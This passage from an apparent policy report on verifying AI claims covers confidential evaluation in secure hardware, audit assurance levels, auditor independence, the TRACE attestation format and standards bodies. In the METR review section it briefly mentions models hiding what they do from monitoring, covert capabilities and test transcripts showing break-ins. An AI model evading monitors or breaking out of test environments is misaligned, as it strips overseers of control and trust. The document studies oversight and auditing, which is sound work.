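| Four processor cores without an enclave, 4-bit model | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% | 2.0% |
| GPU without an enclave, 16-bit model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% | 2.6% |

Schnabl and colleagues report that the enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the same number of cores without one. They also report that it cost 21.7 times as much as a GPU, but that figure matches the price of the processor without the enclave. At their prices, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. Most of the extra cost comes from running a language model without a GPU. They expected a version with protected GPUs to reduce the overhead to as little as five times. Asad and Grunseid later measured overheads of mostly a few per cent for inference with adapted software, which suggests that cost is no longer the main obstacle.

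The other limits matter more. Everyone has to trust the hardware vendor, here Amazon. The parties could run the audit on several makers' TEEs and each accept the result from the one they trust, but then a single broken TEE could leak the model and the questions. The design also relies on memory encryption to stop physical attackers, but interposers have since defeated such encryption on Intel and AMD servers.

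Quantisation poses a risk for anyone who copies the design. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a provider could serve the full model and use the signed link to persuade others that a test of the smaller, quantised copy is a valid approximation. The signature shows only that the copy was made from the full model. In the prototype, the two models' knowledge scores differed by 7.5 percentage points, partly because their set-ups also allowed different lengths of text. A standard should require a test of the version that customers get.

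Releasing only an overall score keeps the model and the questions secret, but it also prevents the auditor from reading the failed answers. A toxicity rate of 2.4% means about 12 toxic answers in 500. Those could be 12 mild insults, or 11 mild insults and one set of instructions for self-harm. An auditor needs to read at least some of the answers, perhaps in a secure room at the developer's office.

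The US government is researching this kind of testing. In March 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that works on AI testing, signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for computing on several organisations' data without pooling it. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), they will use OpenMined's PySyft software to study evaluations in which the data, the model or the benchmark stays confidential, and the research will inform voluntary standards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried PySyft with protected Nvidia H100s, though only on small systems that weren't in production.

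### Four levels of audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that independent experts with access to confidential information check AI companies' safety and security claims. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how far a reader can rely on an audit. Its lead author also led the 2020 report on verifiable claims.

| Level | Time and rough cost | Access | Can find | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
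| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of one system through its API, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in the paperwork | Differences between paperwork and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals; samples of training logs; decision records; staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results | Hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
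| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, including weights; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampered monitoring equipment; collusion |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs everywhere; hardware samples; surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new ways to cheat |

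Brundage and colleagues call their cost estimates very uncertain. They want AAL-1, which was already possible when they wrote, to be the minimum for frontier AI. They want the most advanced companies to reach AAL-2 soon, and they expected that level to become possible by mid-2026.

The two highest levels need technology that isn't ready. AAL-3 calls for records of computing use with cryptographic evidence of their origin, such as proof of training, and AAL-4 calls for hardware evidence that holds up against a well-funded and determined cheater. The paper suggests early 2027 for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4, if investment starts soon. Both dates look optimistic, because proofs of whole training runs and tamper-resistant AI servers aren't available yet.

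These audit levels are separate from the four attacker levels described earlier, which grade hardware evidence. A certificate should state both, because a service could have excellent attestation but only a three-week audit.

The paper's most useful warning is about four "abstraction errors", in which an auditor is right about one component but wrong about the company. An auditor may examine the best-behaved model while the company runs riskier ones elsewhere. Settings may change after the audit. Safe components may combine into an unsafe product, for example when a well-behaved model gains access to tools. And a company may protect its public service well but leave its stored weights exposed. Hashes and receipts deal with much of the first two errors for one customer's service but do little about the other two, so auditors' time is best spent on those.

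### Independence

Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of how auditors, too, can fail when they earn most of their money from a few large clients. They want auditors to disclose financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want standard contracts so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company has to pay for the audit.

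The best-known arrangement so far is between Anthropic and METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces employee-like access for a METR team and says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings.

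Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has.

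The strongest objection to relying on these audits is that a developer can withdraw the auditor's access. Even an honest auditor has a reason to soften a harsh report if they expect to lose access over it. Such audits still provide some check, since METR has published harsh conclusions about Anthropic. A standard could require contracts that guarantee access for a fixed term, whatever the auditor finds.

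### What METR could see and what it could publish

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of serious harm from misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer didn't intend) is low. It divides the argument into eight numbered claims, one of which is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

METR staff read the internal version of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public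 evidence suggested.

Anyone who read only the public version would therefore have overestimated the monitoring. Cryptography wouldn't have corrected this, because a signed log could prove that the monitoring software examined every session in July, but not that it would detect a model hiding what it was doing. To judge that, somebody had to read about the cases where monitoring had failed.

For their 2026 review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's report, and they call the review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review, although it made no redactions. *Frontier AI Auditing* counts a similar exercise, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), among the first AAL-1 audits. But AAL-1, the lowest level, typically includes hands-on testing of the system, so a strict reader might place the 2026 review below it.

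By November, METR had much deeper access but could disclose less of what it saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, along with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Its companion, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that catastrophic risk was low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

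*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public report described its research as significantly faster with AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. If that figure were 2% too low, the public statement would be false. A claim that a quantity is above or below a threshold should therefore include the estimate and its uncertainty.

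Companies will always withhold some information, sometimes for good reasons. A standard can still require each audit report to disclose who could redact it, whether they did, and whether the missing material affected the conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) has a good model for the wording. It states that, except where noted, no additional redacted information from any of the four participating companies was important to its conclusions.

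Outside scrutiny can also help before the auditor reads anything. Anthropic's first search for tests with accidental internet access covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three break-ins. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff gathering transcripts for METR noticed that the search had missed a batch, which contained a fourth incident.

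### Dividing a claim between machines and people

An assurance case can set out how a claim's parts fit together, but the drafter still has to decide who settles each part. One workable procedure is:

1. Write down the decision that depends on the claim, such as whether nurses may use the chatbot to look up doses.
2. List everything that has to be true for that decision to be sound.
3. For each item, ask whether two competent strangers with the same records and the same written rule would always reach the same verdict. If so, leave it to software. If they might disagree but could argue from evidence, give it to an auditor. If no available evidence would come close to settling it, mark it unproved.
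4. Look inside each item given to software for a choice that somebody made, such as the test, the pass mark or the approved measurement. List that choice separately and give it to an auditor.
5. For each auditor's judgement, record who made it, what they saw, what they couldn't see or publish, who paid, and when it lapses.

For the hospital, the result might look like this:

| What has to be true | Who settles it | How |
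|---|---|---|
| The tested release gives every answer | Software | Attestation and receipts |
| This test ran on that release and produced this score | Software | A signed record from the TEE that ran it |
| The serving software sends every question to the release | Auditor | Review of the code; software then confirms that the server runs it |
| The questions resemble those that nurses ask | Auditor | Pharmacists compare the test with a sample of real questions |
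| The marking was correct | Auditor | A pharmacist marks some answers again |
| The pass mark is strict enough | Hospital, with advice | A decision about acceptable harm |
| The model behaves the same way outside tests | Unproved | Some evidence from monitoring and research |
| The provider hasn't tampered with its own hardware | Unproved if it owns the building | Seals and inspections help |

In mathematics, technical evidence can leave auditors little to check. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, notes that anyone can download an AI's machine-checkable proofs and verify them in minutes. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means, but that is much less work than judging a medical test.

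Claims about dangerous AI are at the other extreme. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Companies don't make structured, standardised claims that others can cleanly confirm or refute, and nobody has settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Anthropic's eight numbered claims provide some of that structure, but several depend on words like "unlikely" and "low", so two honest auditors could read the same evidence and disagree. With today's methods, a committee that applied the procedure strictly would mark much of such an argument unproved. That would be uncomfortable for the company, but researchers would learn where they most need better measurements.

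The published result should keep the three categories apart. For the hospital, it could read:

> Software checks that every answer comes from release 7c1e… and has confirmed that this release scored 500 out of 500 on the laboratory's test. Two pharmacists, paid by the hospital, read every question and the marking, and judged the test suitable for adult doses but unsuitable for children's. Nobody has shown that the model behaves the same way outside tests, or that the provider has not tampered with its own hardware. This statement expires on 7 June 2027, or earlier if the release changes.

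This statement is longer than a "verified" badge, but a head nurse could act on it by keeping the chatbot off the children's ward. Taylor wants US agencies to ask for similar details when they buy AI: which constraints somebody checked, by what method, and with what uncertainty.

### Strong proofs of weak tests

A certificate full of hashes and signatures looks rigorous, so buyers may assume that the test behind it was rigorous too. A provider could exploit this by choosing an easy test and proving that its model passed. Financial auditors call this problem the "expectations gap". The public believes that an audit rules out fraud, but auditors promise much less. Schnabl and colleagues cite research showing that audits can enable "fairwashing", which makes an unfair system look fair.

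In the earlier calculation, a check had to catch at least 25% of false claims to be worth its cost. If an impressive certificate led buyers to drop more of their own precautions, raising the cost of false reassurance from $200,000 to $1 million, the check would have to catch at least 55%.

But leaving out the cryptography would only add doubt about which model was tested, without improving the test. A signed record also establishes which test ran, so a provider can't answer criticism by pointing to a different one. At AAL-2, auditors are supposed to develop statistical signatures to confirm that the audited model is the deployed one. If attestation settles that, they can spend the time on the test's questions instead.

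This reply holds only if somebody independent can examine the test, because publishing only the score can hide a test's weaknesses. Taylor argues that evaluators should publish what they test for, because publishing algorithms has made cryptography more secure. The comparison works less well for individual questions than for methods, because a developer can train a model on published questions. A standard could require laboratories to publish their methods and some sample questions, show the full set to independent reviewers, and release old questions when new ones replace them. The hash in the original record would then prove that the released questions were the ones the model had faced.

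The committee should also test its certificates before adopting them. It could show a draft to 50 hospital buyers and ask what they would let the chatbot do. If many would let it advise on children's doses, the committee needs to rewrite the certificate, even if its signatures are valid.

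## Drafting the standard with industry

A hospital and one provider could put the served-model claim into a contract by themselves, but a standard needs many more organisations to agree. Chip makers must report measurements, cloud companies must pass them on, and laboratories must publish manifests, all in formats that the same verifier can read. These organisations employ most of the people who understand the hardware. They also make most of the claims that the standard should test, so the drafting body's rules matter almost as much as the standard's text.

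### Where to write it

A committee has six obvious places to draft the standard. NIST, the IETF, ISO/IEC and the Open Compute Project already publish documents it would need. OASIS Open is a standards consortium that hosts the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI). The Linux Foundation manages open-source projects and, increasingly, specifications. This table gives a rough estimate of how quickly each one works.

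| Venue | Who decides | Usual pace | Patents | Legal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Its own staff, after public comment | A year or two | NIST may ask holders to promise licences, free or for a reasonable fee | Voluntary for companies, though federal contracts can require it |
| IETF | Nobody votes; chairs judge whether a group has "rough consensus", and a steering group approves | Three to six years for attestation | Participants must disclose patents they know of, but needn't license them | None |
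| ISO/IEC | National standards bodies, with one vote each | About three years | Holders promise licences, free or for a reasonable fee, or the text avoids the patent | The strongest, because laws and public tenders often cite it |
| Open Compute Project | Project groups and a committee, largely from member companies | Months to two years | Contributors license theirs without a fee | None, but large data-centre operators buy to its specifications |
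| OASIS open projects | A board of sponsors, plus technical groups | Months to two years | Mostly free licences from contributors | None at first |
| Linux Foundation | Whoever the project's charter names, often paying members | Months | Depends on the charter | None at first |

All six would describe themselves as open. Anyone can join an IETF mailing list without paying, and a hospital's engineer formally has the same standing as Intel's. In practice, Intel can more easily pay someone to follow the discussion for five years. At ISO/IEC, countries vote, but company engineers do much of the work in the national committees. Most ISO/IEC standards also cost money, so the hospital would have to buy the standard to find out what its provider had promised.

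Companies can buy a formal role in industry consortia. An older Linux Foundation agreement for a specification project offers membership as a steering member, general member or contributor, and requires companies in the first two groups to join the foundation and sign a sponsorship agreement. CoSAI's *Coalition for Secure AI Marks First Anniversary with New Principles* (2025) reports more than 45 partner organisations and lists Google, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia among its "premier sponsors". Sponsors pay for necessary staff and meetings, but few hospitals will buy a seat on a steering committee.

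Some consortia can partly make up for their lack of legal weight by submitting a finished specification to ISO/IEC for a vote. The Joint Development Foundation, the Linux Foundation's arm for specifications, did this with SPDX, a format for listing the components of a piece of software. SPDX became an international standard in 2021. The Appia Foundation is also part of the Joint Development Foundation, according to the Linux Foundation (2026).

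Several organizations should probably each write part of the standard. The missing "model identity" grade belongs at the IETF, which already has the other eight. Evidence from GPUs and network cards fits the Open Compute Project, whose members buy the machines. NIST is a good place for the threat model and the wording of claims, because hospitals can comment on a NIST draft without joining anything. ISO/IEC could then publish the stable parts. With this split, one late document can hold up the others, so each part should cite exact versions of the rest, and a committee should have a fallback for any part that isn't finished.

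### How NIST gets from a concept to a final text

NIST often begins with a concept paper or a call for ideas that sets out the problem and the intended readers, and may then publish an outline. The scope is much easier to change at that point than later. SP 800-239, for example, leaves the building and its staff to another initiative, and few reviewers would expect NIST to add them once a full draft exists.

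The next step is an initial public draft. In 2026 the public had 45 days to comment on IR 8320E, NIST's report on confidential computing, from 29 May to 13 July, and 60 days to comment on SP 800-239, from 27 July to 25 September. An association of hospitals whose technical committee meets once a month would have had one or two meetings to discuss IR 8320E, whereas Intel employed one of the report's three authors.

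The report's title page discloses that the author works for Intel, and Bartock and colleagues state that their prototype is only one possible solution. But the example uses Intel's TEE and attestation service, and the report has no AMD version for readers to copy. A commenter could reasonably request a second worked example on another company's hardware.

NIST numbers every line of the draft. The drafters have little excuse to ignore a comment that identifies a line and supplies replacement wording. For IR 8320E, a hospital could have pointed to the sample policy that sets firmware enforcement to "false" and proposed one that also requires the hash of an approved program. All comments on the report are subject to release under the US Freedom of Information Act, so companies should leave trade secrets out of them. Outsiders can also find out who asked for which change, though they may have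 to file a request.

Both drafts also include a call for patent claims. NIST asks to be told about any patent or pending application that an organisation would have to use to comply. It may require a patent holder to declare that it has no such patent, or to promise licences on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, with or without a fee. The promise must also bind anyone who later acquires the patent, so that a chip maker cannot escape it by selling the patent to another firm.

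Patent licences for a "reasonable" fee suit companies that sell hardware better than volunteers who write free verification software, because the volunteers have no sales income to pay the fee. The hospital's claim depends on independent verifiers, so a committee should push for free licences on anything a verifier needs, even if it accepts fees for patents on the servers.

After the comment period, NIST staff decide which suggestions to accept and revise the text. They can publish another draft if the changes are large. No outside body votes, but NIST's editorial review board must approve the final version. Bartock and colleagues note that federal agencies may use the concepts in their report even before NIST finishes related publications, so careless wording in an early document can spread before anyone corrects it.

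### Research agreements and zero drafts

NIST also works with companies under cooperative research and development agreements, such as the one between CAISI and OpenMined. US law lets a federal laboratory contribute staff, equipment and facilities to the joint work, but not give its partner money. The partner can contribute the same things, as well as money. In return, it gets the option of an exclusive licence, within an agreed field, to inventions that the laboratory's employees make under the agreement.

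These agreements can give NIST access to hardware and models that it couldn't otherwise test. But the licence option could leave one company with the exclusive licence to a jointly invented test method. If the standard required that method, competitors would need that company's permission to comply. The partners should agree on how to license such methods before the research starts.

In 2025 NIST began experimenting with "zero drafts". It gathers ideas from the public, writes a preliminary text and gives it to an outside standards body, which takes it through its own formal process. The first topics included documentation for datasets and models, and methods for testing AI systems. NIST hopes to speed up standards work and to hear from people who can't spend years on a committee.

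Having NIST write a zero draft seems like a good idea because the first text usually fixes the vocabulary and scope. If no public agency writes one, the company that can spare the most engineers probably will. But once NIST hands over the text, it loses control of it, and the outside body can delete whatever its members dislike. A zero draft on verifiable claims should therefore include the reason for each requirement and the kind of organisation that asked for it. Anyone comparing the draft with the published standard could then see which kinds of organisation had their requests removed.

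### How long agreement took at the IETF

The IETF's working group on remote attestation was circulating drafts of its architecture in 2020 and published it as RFC 9334 in January 2023. RFC 9334 defines the roles and the routes that evidence can take, but it doesn't define a message format. The token format, RFC 9711, followed in April 2025. The IETF's *EAR* (2026), which defines the format for a verifier's results, was still a draft in May 2026.

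It took about three years to agree on vocabulary and about five to agree on a token. Nvidia's H100 came out during that period, and by 2026 researchers were measuring the protected mode of the B300. If a standard for AI servers took as long and named particular chips, it would describe machines that data centres had already replaced.

The slow work paid off because nobody has to repeat it. Several people have since built on the shared roles and token format. Messous proposed the token profile for AI agents in February 2026. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a signed format for everything that happens in an agent's session, including its messages, tool use and written reasoning.

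Neither proposal is a standard. Anyone can post an Internet-Draft, and it expires after six months unless its author renews it. Messous's February version was due to expire on 27 August. When a vendor advertises that its product follows an IETF draft, a buyer should ask whether a working group has adopted the draft and which version the product follows.

### TRACE, from a vendor's summit to a foundation

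TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) shows how much faster a company can move when those parts already exist. OPAQUE, which sells confidential-computing software for AI, created TRACE as a format for signed records of what an AI agent ran. An agent is a model that carries out tasks using tools such as databases and payment systems. OPAQUE presented TRACE in June 2026 at the Confidential Computing Summit, which it founded and now hosts with the Linux Foundation. On 25 August, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that OPAQUE had contributed the specification to the foundation.

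Sources differ slightly on who built it. The Linux Foundation lists AMD, Intel, Microsoft, OPAQUE and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a research institute in Abu Dhabi, as joint developers. TII (2026) names four founding collaborators and describes Microsoft as a supporter. The difference matters to anyone who takes Microsoft's listing as a sign that its cloud will produce these records.

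#### What a record contains

The project's page for *TRACE v0.1* (2026), written just before the launch, includes a sample record for an agent that processes payments. The whole record is a single IETF token. Besides an issue time and a public key, it has nine main parts:

| Part | Sample contents | What a valid signature leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The agent's identity on its network | Who answers for the agent's actions |
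| Model | Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a version and a weight hash | Whether those weights produced the output |
| Runtime | AMD SEV-SNP, a software measurement, and a link to AMD's key service | Whether anyone has examined the software |
| Policy | A hash of the agent's rules, in "enforce" mode | Whether the rules are sensible |
| Data class | "Confidential" | Whether somebody labelled the data correctly |
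| Tool transcript | A hash, and a count of three calls | Whether the tools returned true information |
| Build provenance | SLSA Level 2, with the build service and a hash | Whether the source code is safe |
| Appraisal | "Affirming", with the verifier and its policy | How strict the verifier was |
| Transparency | A link to an entry in a public registry | Whether the operator left out other records |

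The project overstates its case when it describes each field as independently verifiable. Even the weight hash is hard for the record's own maker to confirm. A company that runs a payments agent on Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have to copy the hash from Anthropic, because Anthropic doesn't give customers the weights needed to compute it.

TRACE has no single grade for a record's strength. The sample record uses two scales from other standards, SLSA's build levels and the IETF's tiers for a verifier's conclusion. Its appraisal is in the best tier, but its build provenance is at Level 2, one level below what would suit the hospital's serving software.

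The sample also contains a dating mistake. Its issue time, stored as a count of seconds, converts to 23 June 2025, which is a year before the date in its registry link and three months before the date in the model's version number. The sample is only an illustration, but programmers often start from it, and a verifier with a sensible freshness rule would reject it.

The hospital would need a nonce, a hash of the individual answer, the numerical precision and evidence from a GPU, none of which the sample record contains. A committee could add these in a profile. OPAQUE designed TRACE mainly to show which tools an agent used and under which rules, so the omissions are reasonable.

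#### The limits its makers state

Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, leads work on cMCP, the reference software that produces TRACE records. cMCP sits between an agent and its tools. Inside a TEE, it checks each call against the policy, then allows the call, blocks it or removes part of it. In *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary*, Siddique (2026) acknowledges that a record shows which policy the software loaded and how it decided each call, but can't show that the policy was right. Siddique also accepts that attestation assumes an attacker without physical access to the machine, and cites TEE.fail.

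At the time, the record covered only this gateway and not the server that runs the tool, though OPAQUE planned to extend attestation to tool servers later. Citing the project's documentation, Mboizi (2026) adds in *Linux Foundation Takes Stewardship of TRACE to Build Trust in AI Agents* that TRACE doesn't protect a TEE against side channels or record a model's chain of thought. The proposal from Birkholz, Heldt and Steele would record the chain of thought, which would give investigators more to read but put more private information into the log.

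The format also covered hardware that the software did not yet support. The page for v0.1 lists Nvidia's H100 as a supported platform, but five weeks later Siddique still described protected GPUs as future work for cMCP. By then the team had tested its AMD and Intel verifiers on real evidence from Microsoft's and Google's clouds. Those tests are meaningful progress for a young project, and more useful to a committee than a list of supporters.

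#### What 135,000 downloads show

The Linux Foundation reports that TRACE was downloaded nearly 135,000 times in ten weeks from PyPI, the public library programmers use to install Python software. But many companies rebuild and test their software automatically, and each build may download its components again. A company that did this 50 times a day would make 3,500 downloads in ten weeks, so fewer than 40 such companies could account for the total.

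A download shows only that someone was interested, not that anyone produced a record on protected hardware or that a customer refused a service because a record failed. Siddique writes that a format becomes a standard only when more than one party relies on it. By that measure, the project would do better to publish the number of independent verifiers and the decisions that depend on them.

#### Who governs it

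TRACE's planned host changed repeatedly during the summer. Before the launch, its makers planned to submit it to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation project for agent software. On 16 July, OPAQUE (2026) still listed it among the specifications for that foundation and said it had contributed TRACE's main ideas to a CoSAI working group. The August announcement named CoSAI as host of the technical work. According to a note in Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026), the Linux Foundation and OPAQUE later removed all mentions of CoSAI from their statements.

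The correction matters because CoSAI belongs to OASIS. A specification owned by the Linux Foundation but written in an OASIS project could have been subject to two sets of rules on voting and patents. An engineer deciding whether to contribute needs to know which set applies.

The Linux Foundation promised "vendor-neutral governance", but its announcement included no voting rules, patent terms or procedure for approving changes. The specification was a draft, and its makers warned that changes before version 1.0 could break existing software. They published v0.1 under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone copy and adapt the text. That licence expressly excludes patents, so a company that implements TRACE needs a separate patent promise from the firms that wrote it.

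Other vendors are taking the same route. In July 2026, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, which develops open security tools for AI. The alliance moved to the Linux Foundation on 2 September, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026). Such a transfer changes who owns the name and the documents, but the same engineers usually keep writing the documents. Whether TRACE has become neutral will be clearer in a year or so, when outsiders can count how many approved changes came from people who don't work for its founders and check whether the founders have ever been overruled.

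For now, TRACE is a good source of components for a standard because it reuses existing standards, its developers state its limits, and anyone can read it. But it would be premature for a regulator to require it by name.

### Keeping vendors from taking over the text

Vendors can capture a standard without conspiring or breaking any rules. If most of the people drafting it work for companies that would have to produce the evidence, expensive evidence tends to become optional, because each engineer can honestly explain why a requirement would be awkward for their own product.

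A voting rule can require every group to have some say in a change. Suppose a committee has 12 seats: four for claimants and their suppliers, four for relying parties, and four for independent testers and researchers. If a change needs nine votes, any two groups have only eight, so at least one member of the third must agree. The rule also lets any one group block a change that the other two want. Requiring nine votes may be acceptable for the definition of a claim, but it's too slow for an urgent security fix. The committee could pass urgent fixes by simple majority and have them expire after six months unless nine members confirm them.

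Giving organizations such as hospitals seats on the committee doesn't help if they can't afford to fill them. A hospital that lends the committee an engineer for one day a week gives up a fifth of that person's time for years, and its competitors benefit just as much. Large claimants should pay into a common fund that covers these costs, and someone other than the claimants should choose who receives the money. The committee should also publish every comment and its reply without waiting for a freedom-of-information request.

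An open format can still lock customers in. Siddique proposes that anyone should be able to produce evidence for free, while companies charge for vouching for it at scale, much as commercial authorities issue certificates for websites. Siddique acknowledges that a commercial authority would bring back some concentration of power, and that a format tends to drift towards the needs of its largest implementer. There is a small sign of this in v0.1, where the list of supported platforms includes "opaque" beside the chip makers' technologies, with a note telling users to contact the maintainers.

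The best protection is to make switching part of the approval test. Before publication, two companies that share no code should each build a producer of records and a verifier, and each verifier should accept the other company's good records and reject its bad ones. The IETF has long required at least two independent, interoperable implementations before a specification can reach the highest level of maturity. A second test, just as important for the hospital, should confirm that it can replace its verifier without the provider changing its servers. A standard should also drop any permitted value, such as a platform name, that outsiders can't test using public documents.

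### Compromises nobody can test

Committees often end a disagreement by choosing words that both sides can interpret as they like. Suppose one cloud company wants to refresh attestation every 24 hours and another once a week. "At appropriate intervals" would satisfy both companies, but the hospital wouldn't know how often to expect a refresh. An honest compromise would require a refresh every 24 hours in the profile for medical uses and every seven days in the basic one. If the members can't agree on any number, they should leave the requirement out and record the disagreement, so that a buyer knows to set its own limit.

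People who draft a standard have trouble noticing vague wording because they remember what they meant. The committee can give the draft to two laboratories that took no part in writing it, along with 20 sample bundles of evidence, some good, some false and some incomplete. Each laboratory decides separately which bundles to accept. If they disagree about one, the committee reconsiders the clause that caused the disagreement. This takes a few weeks and would catch many of the ambiguities that otherwise end up in court.

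### Fixing the text too early

AI changes quickly, so it is risky to settle a standard's details early. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used way for agents to call tools, removed sessions in its 28 July 2026 release, about five weeks after TRACE's launch. Siddique reports that OPAQUE's software still signed one record per session by default, though operators could choose one per call. An international standard that had fixed the session as its unit in June would have needed an amendment by the end of July.

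Waiting is also risky. OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, quoted by TII, wants portable evidence before the market "hardens around incompatible vendor trust systems". OPAQUE would profit from early adoption of its own format, but the worry is reasonable, because a hospital that signs a ten-year contract built around one chip maker's attestation system will be reluctant to switch.

A committee can publish early if it keeps the lasting parts of the standard separate from the parts that will change. The definition of a served-model claim, the roles of the parties and the rule that missing evidence never counts as a pass could remain stable for years. Accepted chips, minimum firmware versions, signature algorithms and record formats belong in separate lists that a small group can update every month. MCP implementers now get a year's notice before a feature is removed. That much notice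 would suit a change of record format, but it would be far too long for a chip whose root seed has leaked. The committee should be able to remove that chip from the list the same day.

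## Testing, certifying and enforcing the standard

After the committee agrees on a text, it has to show that organisations can follow the standard, and somebody has to check which ones do. This takes eight steps, each with a typical mistake:

| Step | For the hospital's claim about the served model | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Reference implementation | Free software that produces and checks receipts | Other programmers copy its bugs |
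| Conformance tests | A public set of good, false and incomplete evidence, with the correct verdict for each item | The set contains only good evidence |
| Pilot | Three providers and five hospitals use the standard for three months | Nobody tries to cheat |
| Accredited laboratories | An outside body checks that each laboratory can run the tests | Providers choose the most lenient laboratory |
| Certificate with an expiry date | A signed statement of the version, scope and attacker level | The product changes and the certificate doesn't |
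| Public register | A searchable list of certificates and their status | It lists products but not their components |
| Incident reports | The provider reports failures within a fixed time | Customers hear last |
| Withdrawal | The certifier can suspend or cancel a certificate | Only the provider can start the process |

Most of the conformance tests should use evidence that a verifier must reject. *SoK* (Patel, 2026) reviews how Common Criteria evaluations fail, drawing on public records and work at an accredited US laboratory. Evaluators spend most of their day deliberately causing faults, such as breaking a chain of certificates to see whether a device rejects it. The device must also reject it for the right reason. A verifier might reject a bundle with seven GPU reports from an eight-GPU server only because it can't read the file, then accept the same seven reports in another format.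 Each verdict in the test set therefore needs a stated reason.

Some failures are hard to trigger from outside. Patel describes evaluators relying on modified versions of a product, which means they test something slightly different from what customers buy. The standard could require every provider to offer a documented way to load an unapproved model on a test server and check that the service does not answer.

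In a three-month pilot, a hospital that receives 10,000 answers a day would collect about 900,000 receipts. The claim fails on any day when more than ten receipts are missing or unreadable. If ordinary network faults lose 12 receipts on a typical day, honest providers will keep failing, and the committee will have to change the limit or the software. The pilot also needs someone to secretly swap the model on a few days, to test how often the checks detect fraud. Without those swaps, the committee would learn only how often honest providers fail.

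In Common Criteria, the vendor chooses and pays the laboratory, which economists have long criticised. Patel mentions a certified PIN-entry device that researchers defeated with a small hole and a paperclip. An AI standard could assign laboratories by lottery from an accredited list, and the accreditation body could occasionally send each laboratory a product with a known fault.

### Waiting for a certificate

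The experience of FIPS 140 shows what can happen when every certificate has to pass through one office. FIPS 140 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and protects keys. A laboratory tests the module, and NIST then reviews the laboratory's report. The public tracker sec-certs records how long modules spend on NIST's list. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for an Amazon module and sec-certs' entry for an Intel one show these times:

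| Module | Waiting for review | Review and comments | Total by last recorded stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Nitro Card Security Engine | 329 days | 48 days | 377 days, to June 2026 |
| Intel FNIC Control Plane | 250 days | 91 days | 341 days, to May 2026 |

The review itself took reviewers and laboratories only two or three months. The rest of the time was spent waiting in a queue, and neither period includes the laboratory's earlier tests. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* puts the whole process at 18 to 30 months and more than $200,000.

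The queue formed because the programme had too few staff. Lawlor (2025), in a presentation from a testing laboratory, estimated that it had about 15 staff and 236 modules in process. It had issued seven validations in August and September, and at that rate clearing the list would have taken more than five years. NIST planned to speed up by giving some simpler modules a more limited review, and the wait seems to have shortened. One vendor submitted a module in May 2026 and expected a certificate by the end of the year (Archer, 2026, *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*).

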